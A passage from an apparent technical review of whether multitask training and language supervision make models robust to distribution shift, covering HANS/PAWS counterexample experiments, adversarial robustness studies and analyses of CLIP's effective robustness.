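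The other target task was to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases. The training data were 364,000 pairs of questions from Quora, in which pairs with the same words nearly always mean the same thing. The test set, PAWS, breaks this pattern by swapping words, as in "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

The inference experiments added a second inference dataset (SNLI), the Quora pairs and PAWS to the training data, and the paraphrase experiments added MNLI, SNLI and HANS. All datasets shared one pre-trained network, but each had its own output layer, so the experiment tests training on several tasks without a language interface. The table shows accuracy in per cent. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pre-trained on about ten times as much text.

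| Model | Test set | Target task only | With extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | HANS | 62.5 | 68.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | HANS | 74.1 | 72.8 |
| BERT-base | PAWS (Quora) | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| RoBERTa-base | PAWS (Quora) | 42.6 | 51.7 |
| BERT-base | PAWS (Wikipedia) | 46.9 | 52.0 |
| RoBERTa-base | PAWS (Wikipedia) | 49.6 | 57.7 |

Accuracy on ordinary test data changed by at most one point. The gains on PAWS are large, but random guessing would average 50%, so even the best of these models was not good at the task. On HANS, other changes helped more than extra tasks did. Replacing BERT with RoBERTa added 11.6 points. Earlier work had reported 53.8% for BERT-base, and Tu and colleagues raised this to 62.5% by fine-tuning longer, for up to 20 passes through the data.

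To find out where the gains came from, Tu and colleagues looked for counterexamples in the training data. MNLI has 727 pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it, or about one pair in 540. The Quora data have 247 pairs with identical words and different meanings. When the team removed 228 of these from the Quora data, the multitask BERT model's accuracy on PAWS fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, close to the 36.1% of the single-task model. Removing 228 random pairs cost only 1.6 points, and so did removing the 727 counterexamples from MNLI, which was an extra task here. The extra tasks had therefore mostly helped the model learn from rare counterexamples in the target data. (The comparison with 36.1% is imperfect, because the single-task model had kept its counterexamples.)

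The results on HANS fit this explanation. Of the 727 counterexamples in MNLI, 85% involve simple word overlap, one of the three patterns that HANS tests. When BERT was trained on extra tasks, its accuracy on that pattern rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. On the other two patterns, which have few counterexamples in MNLI, it rose by 2.8 and 0.4 points.

This mechanism fails if the target data contain no counterexamples. If MNLI labelled every pair with complete word overlap as entailment, counting shared words and working out the grammar would give the same answers on those pairs, so training on them would not favour the grammar. Learning to recognise paraphrases might still teach the shared network about word order, but the output layer for inference learns only from inference labels, and it could ignore word order without increasing its error on those pairs. Tu and colleagues conclude that neither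 pre-training nor multitask training lets these models extrapolate to patterns they have not seen.

The number of counterexamples a model needs also varies with the dataset. When the team trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test set, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, whose sentences are longer and more complex.

### An extra task made from the same data

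When a model is trained on additional datasets, any benefit could come from the new tasks or from the new text. Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, avoided this problem by creating the extra task from the target task's own inputs. They hid parts of each sentence or image and trained the model to fill them in, which is also how the model had been pre-trained.

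The experiments measured worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group of examples where it does worst. The Waterbirds dataset consists of pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. The two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. A model that relies on the background does badly on waterbirds on land, and average accuracy can hide this failure.

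A small artificial example shows why reconstructing inputs might help. It has one sound feature and one spurious one, each centred on +1 or −1, with variances of 0.6 and 0.1 respectively. Noise with a variance of 1 is added to both. The best weight for recovering a feature from its noisy copy is v/(v + 1), where v is the feature's variance plus its squared mean. This gives 1.6/2.6 ≈ 0.62 for the sound feature and 1.1/2.1 ≈ 0.52 for the spurious one, so reconstruction favours the sound feature. This happens only because the sound feature varies more, which may not be true in real data.

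Even in this example, the extra task helped only when the shared layer had little capacity. With a tight limit on the layer's weights, worst-group accuracy was 94% with reconstruction and 64% without it. With a loose limit, it was 0% with reconstruction and 48% without it. A model with enough capacity could reconstruct both features and still use the spurious one for its main task, as expected from the capacity argument against elimination.

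On real data, Kulkarni and colleagues therefore added an L1 penalty, which pushes the activations of the last shared layer towards zero. They compared this with ordinary training and three methods designed to improve worst-group accuracy. JTT trains a model once, finds the examples it gets wrong, and gives them more weight in a second round. BR-DRO also reweights examples, but limits how complex the reweighting can be. GroupDRO directly minimises the loss on the worst group and is the only one that needs a group label for every training example. All of them used group labels on validation data to choose the final model. CivilComments is a set of online comments to classify as toxic or not, with groups defined by the identities the comments mention.

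| Method | CivilComments | MNLI | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.3 | 67.6 | 85.4 |
| JTT | 67.8 | 67.5 | 85.9 |
| BR-DRO | 68.9 | 68.5 | 86.7 |
| Extra task with L1 penalty | 68.2 | 69.7 | 87.5 |
| GroupDRO | 69.9 | 78.0 | 93.9 |

Adding the extra task worked about as well as the methods that train without group labels, although several of the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. GroupDRO, which uses group labels, remained 8.3 points ahead on MNLI and 6.4 on Waterbirds. When labels identify the training examples that break the pattern, using those labels works better than adding this task.

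The penalty was necessary on Waterbirds, where reconstruction alone scored 85.3%, no better than ordinary training. But on a smaller version of CivilComments with no group labels, reconstruction alone scored 58.3%, and adding the penalty lowered this to 53.7%. The method also depended on pre-training. When the team trained on Waterbirds from scratch, worst-group accuracy was 12.0%, compared with 49.9% for JTT. They suggest that a new network cannot learn to reconstruct images well enough from such a small dataset for the task to help.

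### Deliberate perturbations

Adversarial examples are a harsher test than an ordinary distribution shift, because the attacker looks for the small change that most increases the model's error. Results on them may not carry over to other shifts. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples partly because they are trained on too few tasks.

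Their theory measures vulnerability by the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows how fast the error can grow as pixels change. If an attacker targets M tasks at once, the relevant gradient is the average over those tasks, and gradients that point in different directions partly cancel. When each pair of gradients has correlation ρ, vulnerability is proportional to

√((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M).

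For four unrelated tasks this is 0.5, half the value for a single task. With ρ = 0.5 it is 0.79 for four tasks and still 0.71 for a hundred, so adding similar tasks soon stops helping. The formula also doesn't cover an attacker who targets only one task, because that attacker can follow that task's gradient and ignore the others.

Mao and colleagues tested that case. On Taskonomy, a set of indoor images with labels for many tasks, they trained 110 networks, each on one of 11 main tasks and one extra task. Under attack, 90 of the 110 did better than a network trained on the main task alone, with an average relative improvement of about 10%. The results depended heavily on the extra task. One measure of depth estimation improved by 39% when the extra task was estimating surface curvature, but worsened by 17% when it was predicting shading. The gains were small compared with the damage from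 attacks. On street scenes, an attack cut a segmentation network's overlap score from 48.6 to 10.2, and adding the best extra task raised the score under attack to 11.2.

In *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning* (2022), Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues repeated the test on the same 11 tasks with 935 multitask models. They confirmed the benefit under l2 attacks, which limit the total change to the image, but not under l∞ attacks, which limit the change to each pixel. Both attacks used a limit of 8/255, but on a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels this allows a total change more than 400 times smaller under l2, so the l2 attack was far weaker. The benefit was also unreliable for l∞ limits above 4/255, and most of Mao and colleagues' attacks on single tasks used a limit equivalent to 4/255. With larger networks, 80% of the multitask models were more vulnerable than their single-task counterparts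 when the attack targeted one task.

The weight given to each task in training also affects measured robustness. Mao and colleagues found that adding segmentation improved depth estimation under attack by 59%. Ghamizi and colleagues found no benefit from the same pair of tasks when they weighted them equally. The attack increased the depth error by 5.6 times its original value without segmentation and by 5.7 times with it. With tuned weights, the increase fell to 1.3 times, but under Auto-PGD, a stronger attack that adjusts itself as it runs, the increase was 18 times, compared with about 23 for depth alone. Much of the apparent protection came from gradients that misled the simpler attack. Mao and colleagues had given their extra tasks a weight of 0.1 or 0.01, so some of their gains may have had the same cause.

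Ghamizi and colleagues also derived a bound on how much a new task can add to a model's vulnerability. When the tasks are weighted equally, the bound depends on how vulnerable the new task and the weakest existing task are, but not on the number of tasks. Under Auto-PGD attacks, adding a second kind of depth estimation to the equally weighted depth model reduced the increase in error from 24 times to 13.5 times, while adding an edge task raised it slightly to 25 times. Researchers have therefore chosen tasks selectively in later work. *GAT* (2023) combines selected extra tasks with training on attacked images, which raised a robustness score on medical images from 50% to 83%.

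### Corrupted images

Blur, noise and bad weather are closer to the shifts that occur when a model is deployed. In an appendix to *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues compared single-task and multitask networks on images with such corruptions, at five levels of severity. They froze each network's shared layers and refitted its output layers on corrupted images. This tests whether the shared features remain useful, but not how well an unchanged model performs on corruptions that were absent from its training.

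The results were mixed. On indoor scenes, multitask features were more robust in one network architecture and less robust in another. On street scenes, Elich and colleagues report a slight benefit for depth estimation, but it depends on the measure. They compared multitask and single-task networks in two architectures, using six ways of balancing the tasks in each. Relative depth error grew proportionally less in the multitask network in nine of the twelve comparisons, but absolute depth error grew proportionally less in only three. In one architecture, all six multitask networks had lower absolute error on corrupted images than the single-task network because their error on clean images was already lower. The team found no pattern that held across tasks, corruptions, architectures and datasets.

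### The number of tasks and their spread

*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes 480 small transformers that learned tasks from examples in the prompt. The number of training tasks ranged from 4 to 2,048, and an angle between 15° and 180° set how widely those tasks were spread. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow range did well on similar tasks and badly on distant ones. Even with 2,048 training tasks, models did well on distant tasks only when the angle was at least about 120°, and adding layers did not change that threshold. Models trained on too few tasks failed on both similar and distant tasks, even when the spread was wide.

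*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained groups of simulated agents on recorded behaviour. As the number of training tasks grew, performance on held-out tasks rose and then levelled off. In one environment, however, held-out performance kept rising while performance on the training tasks fell, as one would expect if shared solutions were replacing task-specific ones.

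In these experiments, more tasks help when they cover something the earlier ones missed, and a badly chosen task can do harm. The effect at the scale of a foundation model is much less clear. The image and language experiments used at most 11 tasks, and their evidence on model size is inconsistent. Larger image networks lost the benefit under attack, while RoBERTa gained nothing from extra tasks on HANS but nine points on PAWS. Those networks also had a separate output layer for each task. In a model that answers every task in words, a counterexample in one dataset could directly correct the outputs for another, but none of these experiments could detect that.

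## CLIP compared with classifiers trained on ImageNet

CLIP provides evidence at a much larger scale, but this evidence comes from comparing the finished model with others, not from adding training tasks one at a time. Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with ImageNet classifiers on seven natural shifts that Taori and colleagues had studied. CLIP was far more robust than classifiers with the same ImageNet accuracy. Later work has questioned both the measurement of this robustness and the explanation for it.

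### Seven shifted test sets

The best CLIP model, given only class names, scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as ResNet-101, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on the seven shifted test sets as on ImageNet itself. The gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy was up to 75% smaller for the CLIP models than for ordinary classifiers. A 75% reduction would shrink a 40-point drop to 10 points.

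CLIP also did better on most of these sets than classifiers with much higher ImageNet accuracy. The table compares it with Noisy Student, a classifier whose training added 300 million machine-labelled images to ImageNet. Figures are percentage accuracy. For the two video sets, each figure is the average of single-frame accuracy and a stricter score that also takes neighbouring frames into account.

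| Test set | Contents | Noisy Student | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Ordinary photographs (the reference) | 88.3 | 76.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected much as ImageNet's were | 80.2 | 70.1 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong | 84.9 | 77.2 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions | 74.7 | 88.9 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Sketches | 47.6 | 60.2 |
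| ObjectNet | Household objects in unusual positions and from unusual viewpoints | 68.5 | 72.3 |
| ImageNet-Vid | Video frames | 85.1 | 92.3 |
| Youtube-BB | Frames from YouTube videos | 65.6 | 91.9 |

Over the seven shifted sets, CLIP averages 79.0% and Noisy Student 72.4%, even though CLIP is 12 points behind on ImageNet. But Noisy Student is still ahead on ImageNet-A and on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet. Radford and colleagues think CLIP's lead on ImageNet-R probably comes from the large amount of creative work in its training data.

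"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" attributes CLIP's lead on video to its language interface. Youtube-BB has a class called "person", but ImageNet has only narrower classes, such as baseball player, bridegroom and scuba diver. An ImageNet classifier is marked correct on "person" if it picks one of these, but few people in ordinary videos fit them. CLIP can use the word "person" directly. Writing class names for each test set, instead of reusing ImageNet's, raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, with most of the gain on a few sets. This is a practical benefit of language, but it comes from using class names that match each test set's labels, so it isn't evidence that CLIP relies less on shortcuts.

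Copies of test images in the training data explain little of the result. Radford and colleagues searched for near-duplicates of images from 35 datasets and found a median overlap of 2.2%, which seldom changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. CLIP also does better on ObjectNet, whose images are newer than CLIP's training data. However, a search for duplicates does not address domain contamination, where the training data include images in the same style as the test images but not copies of them. Radford and colleagues also admit that they repeatedly checked accuracy on full validation sets while developing CLIP, which is unrealistic for a true zero-shot test.

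### Better generalisation or wider coverage

OpenAI's argument that CLIP cannot cheat on a benchmark it never trained on applies only to shortcuts specific to that benchmark. Radford and colleagues add in a footnote that CLIP "can still exploit spurious correlations" that hold in both its training data and the test data. If cows usually stand on grass in both web photographs and the test images, CLIP can use the grass to recognize cows, and the test will not reveal this.

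"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision" warns that the comparison does not isolate a cause. Training on ImageNet may not explain why the other classifiers are fragile, because CLIP's large and varied dataset or its language supervision could produce robustness by themselves. Most of CLIP's effective robustness disappeared when the researchers fitted a new classifier to its features using ImageNet's labels, although the image encoder stayed the same.

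The CLIP paper itself gives a counterexample, MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that beginners in machine learning often use for practice. Zero-shot CLIP read 88.4% of the digits correctly, while logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest methods, scored 92.5%. The team searched CLIP's training data for similar pictures and found almost none.

The comparison was unequal because only the regression had trained on MNIST's examples. A linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to CLIP's frozen features, reached 99.2% when trained on the same examples. The image encoder had therefore captured the differences between the digits, and zero-shot CLIP failed at matching the digits with the right words. CLIP did better on text that resembled its training data. For example, it scored 90.0% on a set of words cropped from natural images.

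Radford and colleagues conclude that CLIP does little to fix the brittle generalisation of deep learning. It avoids the problem by training on so much varied data that most test images are familiar. They call the hope that this data will cover everything "a naive assumption".

CLIP's success may come from the range of images its training data covers, rather than from training on many tasks. If so, its accuracy should fall on images unlike any in that data, as it did on MNIST. If multitask training had taught CLIP to ignore accidental cues, the benefit should have extended to those images too.

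One dataset is weak evidence, but a smaller experiment from the same team also supports the coverage explanation. They trained the same CLIP model twice, once on image-text pairs from YFCC and once on an equal number from CLIP's own collection. Average zero-shot accuracy was almost identical, at 29.6% and 30.0%, but the YFCC model did better on flower species (48.6% against 21.7%) and worse on car models (3.8% against 10.9%). The team suspects that each collection has more pictures of some subjects than the other does. YFCC, for example, may contain many photographs of flowers because photographers often take them. Language supervision and the training objective can't explain these differences, because both models had the same of each.

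### Comparison with human observers

People recognise objects in sketches and silhouettes without special training, which makes them a natural standard for robustness. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. The people saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories. Some sets contained sketches, silhouettes or outlines, but most used synthetic changes such as noise, blur or reduced contrast. These 17 sets therefore test a different kind of shift from the seven sets above.

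The size of the training set had the largest effect on accuracy. Noisy Student was far more accurate than the people overall, and a vision transformer (an image network built like a language model) trained on 14 million images was also more accurate than they were. Neither model learned from captions, so high accuracy on these distortions does not require language supervision. CLIP was about as accurate as the people, who might have done better with more time to look.

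CLIP stood out in which images it got wrong. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with error consistency,

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e),

where o is the share of images on which a person and a model are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected by chance given their accuracies. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. Chance agreement is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If they actually agree on 84% of the images, κ = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. A value of 0 means that the agreement is no better than chance.

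Noisy Student had high accuracy but low error consistency with people. CLIP had the most human-like errors of the models trained on large datasets, but this depended on the kind of image. On five of the 17 sets, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred images, more accurate models also made more human-like errors. CLIP did best on these sets, and SWSL, a pair of standard networks trained on 940 million images with no text encoder, did nearly as well. On the other 12 sets, all models differed substantially from people, and the more robust models' errors were no more consistent with people's.

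Geirhos and colleagues then tested whether better training labels explained CLIP's robustness. They used CLIP to relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet training images and trained a new ResNet-50 on them, but robustness did not improve. This counts against label quality as the cause, but not against captions, because the new labels still only described which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes an image belonged to.

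They also tested a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, and it did very poorly on the altered images. CLIP's training objective was therefore not enough to make a model robust to distortions, and its effect depended on the architecture. Radford and colleagues, in contrast, found that all their zero-shot CLIP models had much higher effective robustness on natural shifts. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns accuracy on mostly synthetic distortions, while the second concerns accuracy on natural shifts relative to ImageNet accuracy. A model that classifies paintings and video frames well may still do poorly on noisy images.

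### Features of robust CLIP models

Another way to look for the source of CLIP's robustness is to examine what its image encoder has learned. *Interpreting CLIP* compares the last layers of 39 models, including robust CLIP models trained on large web collections, the same models after fine-tuning on ImageNet, and ordinary ImageNet classifiers. It also covers CLIP models trained only on ImageNet photographs and the text that originally accompanied them online. These models are especially useful for comparison because they were trained with language supervision but are not robust.

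In many of the robust models, a few components of the image vector are several orders of magnitude larger than the average. Researchers call these outlier features and had previously seen them in language models. The study detects them through kurtosis, which for an image vector h with components h₁, …, h_d is

(1/d) × Σᵢ ((hᵢ − μ) / σ)⁴,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the components. Normally distributed components give a value of 3. One large component among 999 equal ones gives almost 1,000. Many robust CLIP models scored far above 3, while the ImageNet classifiers and the non-robust CLIP models stayed near 3.

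Outlier features could therefore help to identify a robust model when no shifted test data exist. However, they are not necessary for robustness, since fine-tuned CLIP models lost them but kept a significant part of their robustness. The study suggests that training on large and diverse data produces both outlier features and robustness, which would explain why they tend to occur together without one causing the other.

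A separate test measured how many of 1,197 visual concepts, such as objects, textures and colours, each model encoded. A model counted as encoding a concept if a direction in its feature space distinguished images with the concept from images without it at an average precision of at least 0.9. Robust CLIP models encoded many more concepts than ordinary classifiers, but so did some non-robust CLIP models.

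The number of concepts a model encoded also varied with its training text. Non-robust models trained with titles, or with titles and descriptions, encoded many concepts. Adding tags to the text reduced the number to barely more than in an ordinary classifier. Language supervision thus seems to give a model more concepts without necessarily making it robust, which is a problem for any argument that infers reliability directly from richer features.

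In two of OpenAI's vision transformers, the direction that mattered most for classification most clearly encoded the textures "meshed", "flecked" and "perforated". This was also surprising, because one might expect a robust model to depend less on texture and more on shape. However, these labels only describe what the direction can distinguish, so they do not show that the models use texture as a shortcut.

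### The choice of reference test

The 75% figure depends on using ImageNet as the reference test, a choice Shi and colleagues questioned. They compared models trained on ImageNet with small CLIP-style models trained on YFCC, and each group mostly looked more robust when the reference test matched the other group's training data.

The YFCC reference test consisted of 22,550 held-out images whose tags matched the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The shifted data were ImageNetV2, and each model's score on ImageNetV2 was the same whichever reference test was used, so the change of reference test alone reversed the result.

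With both reference tests, the prediction becomes

logit(predicted shifted accuracy) = w₁ × logit(a₁) + w₂ × logit(a₂) + b.

Here a₁ and a₂ are a model's accuracies on the two reference tests. The models used to fit w₁, w₂ and b include some trained on mixtures of the two data sources, so that the fit is not biased towards either source.

An invented example shows how the reversal happens. Model A, trained on ImageNet, scores 75% on the ImageNet test and 50% on the YFCC test. Model B, trained on YFCC, scores 50% on the ImageNet test and 75% on the YFCC test. Both score 51% on the shifted data. If ImageNet is the only reference, B looks more robust because it reaches 51% from a lower starting point. For the same reason, A looks more robust if YFCC is the only reference. With w₁ = w₂ = 0.5 and b = −0.5, the formula predicts about 51% for both models, so neither has any effective robustness.

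Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis with LAION, a public collection of captioned web images. They also tested OpenCLIP, a set of openly available CLIP models that they had not used to fit the formula. The table gives effective robustness in percentage points, averaged over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet Sketch and ObjectNet.

| CLIP-style models | Training data | ImageNet as only reference | Both references |
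|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models trained for the study | YFCC | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| 14 models trained for the study | LAION | 5.96 | 0.00 |
| OpenCLIP | YFCC | 5.98 | 1.26 |
| OpenCLIP | LAION | 22.59 | 1.30 |

On average, nearly all of the apparent advantage disappears with two references, but the results differ between test sets. The LAION version of OpenCLIP still did 7.49 points better than predicted on ImageNet-R, down from 39.80 with one reference, and 1.31 points worse than predicted on sketches.

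The second reference also made the predictions much more accurate. In the LAION comparison, ImageNet accuracy alone explained about 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy, while the two references together explained 98%. A second predictor always improves the fit to the models used in a regression, but this one also improved the predictions for OpenCLIP. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models generally do not have higher effective robustness than standard classifiers.

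This conclusion does not extend directly to the original CLIP. The method needs a reference test that matches each model's training data, and OpenAI has not released the data used to train CLIP. The method also assumes that the two reference tests resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted data. That assumption may be weak for LAION, since captioned images from the web are likely to include drawings and paintings. If the LAION test contains many such images, it partly measures a model's ability to recognise renditions. Controlling for LAION accuracy would then remove some of the advantage that the comparison is meant to detect.

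### Accuracy for users and evidence about causes

One reply to Shi and colleagues is that users care about accuracy on the images they have. Someone who needs to identify sketches will prefer CLIP's 60.2% to Noisy Student's 47.6%, and someone with photographs from unusual viewpoints will prefer CLIP's 72.3% to 68.5%. These figures don't depend on the reference test. *Interpreting CLIP* also keeps ImageNet as its reference, because the study's aim is to explain why most zero-shot CLIP models are clearly more robust than ordinary classifiers on shifts from ImageNet.

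The reply is right about choosing a model, but it does not support the claim that many tasks or a language interface cause robustness. A model can be more accurate on sketches because it has seen more of them. The analysis by Shi and colleagues does not rule out an effect of language either. If captions raised accuracy on the web reference test and the shifted data together, effective robustness with two references would still be close to zero.

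Comparisons of already trained models show that deep learning does not inevitably lead to the large accuracy losses seen in ImageNet classifiers, but they cannot show why CLIP does better. CLIP differs from ResNet-101 in the number and variety of its training images, its training objective, its architecture and its use of text, and any of these could contribute. To isolate the effect of language, researchers have to train models on the same images with and without captions.

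## Training on the same images with and without language

The year after CLIP's release, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, ran experiments of this kind. They tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness:

- the size of the training set (400 million images)
- the training distribution, meaning the kinds of image in that set
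- language during training, in the form of captions
- language at test time, in the form of prompts such as "a photo of a dog"
- the contrastive loss, which trains a model to pick the true image-text pair out of many false ones

They conclude that the training distribution accounts for almost all of the robustness. Dataset size was the easiest cause to rule out, because Taori's and Miller's groups had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. To test the effect of captions, the team needed images with both captions and class labels.

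### ImageNet photographs with their original text

Many of ImageNet's photographs come from Flickr, where the people who posted them had added titles, descriptions and tags. The standard version of ImageNet leaves this text out, but an older release lists the web address of every image. Fang and colleagues used these addresses to recover the text for 463,622 training images and called the result ImageNet-Captions. The text is untidy. For example, a photograph of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night" and has a rambling description. But the text names the correct ImageNet class for 94% of the images.

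The team trained one network on the images and their captions, as in CLIP, and an ordinary classifier with the same image encoder on the same images and their class labels. The classifier reached 48.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 31.5% for the network trained on captions. A fair test of robustness needs models of similar accuracy, so the team also trained classifiers on smaller parts of the data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

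| Training | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, all the images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

The caption model's ImageNet accuracy is about halfway between those of the two classifiers. If captions made a model more robust, its other scores should be above the halfway point. Only its ObjectNet score is, and its sketch score is lower than either classifier's. Fang and colleagues conclude that the caption and label models follow roughly the same trend, and that neither is nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

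Half a million captions may be too few to train a text encoder well, so the team gave the new model the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, already trained on 400 million image-text pairs, and trained only the image encoder from scratch. This raised ImageNet accuracy to 38.3% but did not improve effective robustness.

Another experiment comes closer to testing the language interface alone. The team replaced each caption with a template sentence like "A photo of a {label}", so the text held the same information as a class label. The model trained on these captions scored 50.5% on ImageNet, slightly more than the classifier's 48.7%, but did worse on all five shifted test sets, including ImageNet-R (17.4% compared with 21.5%) and sketches (7.5% compared with 10.8%). The two models also differed in training settings such as the number of passes through the data, so the gaps may have little to do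 with wording. Still, these results show no sign that putting labels into words makes a model more robust.

### Turning captions into class labels

Models trained on ImageNet's photographs were not robust, whether they learned from captions or labels. Fang and colleagues therefore turned to YFCC, the Flickr collection, because CLIP models trained on it do show effective robustness when ImageNet is the reference test. They wanted to know whether training on YFCC's images with almost no language would give the same robustness.

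They began with a network trained on the 15 million images alone, using SimCLR. This method makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains the network to pick out the matching copy from among many other images. The team then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, labelled each image whose caption named exactly one class, and discarded the rest. This left 1.7 million labelled images, 11.4% of the collection, which they used to fine-tune the network as an ordinary classifier.

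The labels were crude, and the classes ranged in size from one image to 280,351. Still, the classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Its effective robustness was also similar. This experiment removes the text encoder and most of the text, but some language remains because the labels come from words that people wrote.

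The two remaining possible causes were prompts and the contrastive loss. In more than a hundred tests with a trained CLIP model, the team varied the class names, the templates and their number, and put random words around the class name. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy. Mixing the model's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Models trained on ImageNet with contrastive losses but no text had little or no effective robustness.

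Fang and colleagues therefore think language helps only indirectly, by making diverse data cheap to collect. To build a labelled dataset, someone has to choose a list of classes and pay people to label images with them consistently. Web images often already come with text, so developers can use far more of them.

Shi and colleagues' objection to the choice of reference test weakens the finding that training on YFCC makes models more robust than training on ImageNet, because that finding compares models trained on different images and uses only ImageNet as the reference. With a second reference test, they found that most of the YFCC models' advantage disappeared. The finding that captions add no robustness still stands, because ImageNet is an equally suitable reference for two models trained on the same ImageNet photographs.

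### A challenge on loss functions and noisy data

Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) disagree with Fang and colleagues mainly about the loss function. The title of their paper, *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, suggests a disagreement about language, but their definition of caption supervision includes class labels found by searching captions for class names. They compared CLIP's loss with the loss of an ordinary classifier trained on labels from the captions. The classifiers were sometimes more robust than the CLIP models on LAION and on CC-12M, a set of 12 million captioned web images, but always less robust on YFCC.

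The YFCC result may differ from that of Fang and colleagues, whose classifier nearly matched CLIP, because of how many images the classifiers learned from. Fang and colleagues' classifier had first learned from all 15 million images through SimCLR. Feuer and colleagues discarded every image whose caption contained no class name, so their classifiers learned from far fewer. Discarding most of a dataset may remove the variety that makes it useful.

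Feuer and colleagues also worried that trends among the inaccurate models in such experiments might not hold for more accurate ones, so they built a smaller problem with 100 ImageNet classes, on which both methods could reach higher accuracy. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test and average accuracy on four shifted versions, in per cent. OpenImages is another set of photographs with human labels.

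| Training data | CLIP: ordinary | CLIP: shifted | Classifier: ordinary | Classifier: shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs (124,000) | 57.4 | 21.7 | 80.1 | 33.3 |
| LAION images only (454,000) | 40.2 | 24.4 | 0 | 0 |
| ImageNet, OpenImages and LAION (713,000) | 53.0 | 29.6 | 83.3 | 54.6 |
| ImageNet and YFCC (4.1 million) | 69.8 | 32.7 | 55.3 | 17.9 |

When the training data included enough carefully labelled images, the classifier was more accurate and did better on shifted data. It learned nothing from LAION alone, where the only labels came from word matching. The large YFCC set improved the CLIP model but made the classifier worse, because most YFCC images belonged to classes outside the 100 in the test. So CLIP's use of captions lets it learn from messy data that harms an ordinary classifier. This fits the view that language helps by making more data usable.

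Captions can also help developers choose images. Feuer and colleagues trained one CLIP model on 2 million random YFCC images and another on 2.2 million whose captions contained a class name. The first averaged 5.4% accuracy on shifted data, and the second averaged 10.8%. Both models trained on captions, so most of the gain must come from the choice of image-text pairs.

In another test, Feuer and colleagues kept the images but blanked out every caption word that did not appear in a class name or the test prompt. Ordinary accuracy fell from 57.4% to 47.6%, and shifted accuracy fell from 21.7% to 17.7%. The extra words had clearly improved both, but the ratio of shifted to ordinary accuracy hardly changed when they were removed (0.378 before and 0.372 after), so they had not made the model more robust relative to its accuracy.

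### When captions beat images alone

The strongest evidence in favour of captions comes from *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues, 2022), which compared CLIP with SimCLR. SimCLR also learns by matching pairs, but it matches altered copies of the same image instead of images and captions. Both methods used the same images, type of image encoder and image alterations. The team then froze each encoder and fitted linear probes for 12 other classification datasets, including aircraft, flowers and food.

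The first comparison used COCO, a set of about 120,000 images. Crowd workers had written five captions for each image, with instructions to describe only the important parts of the scene. Average accuracy on the 12 datasets was 56.0% for SimCLR and 57.5% for CLIP with one caption per image. Choosing one of the five captions at random each time an image came up raised CLIP's accuracy to 61.3%. A classifier trained on COCO's own object labels scored only 47.2%, so captions were much more useful here than labels for learning new tasks.

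When the captions were less helpful, training with them lowered the score. After training on 100,000 YFCC images, SimCLR scored 55.5% and CLIP only 34.7%. These images come from Flickr, where people seldom describe what a photo shows and often use the title to add context instead. Santurkar and colleagues kept the same images but replaced the text with captions generated by the BLIP model. CLIP's score rose to 54.8%, and to 58.8% with five such captions per image. They estimate that one COCO image-caption pair is worth about five from YFCC.

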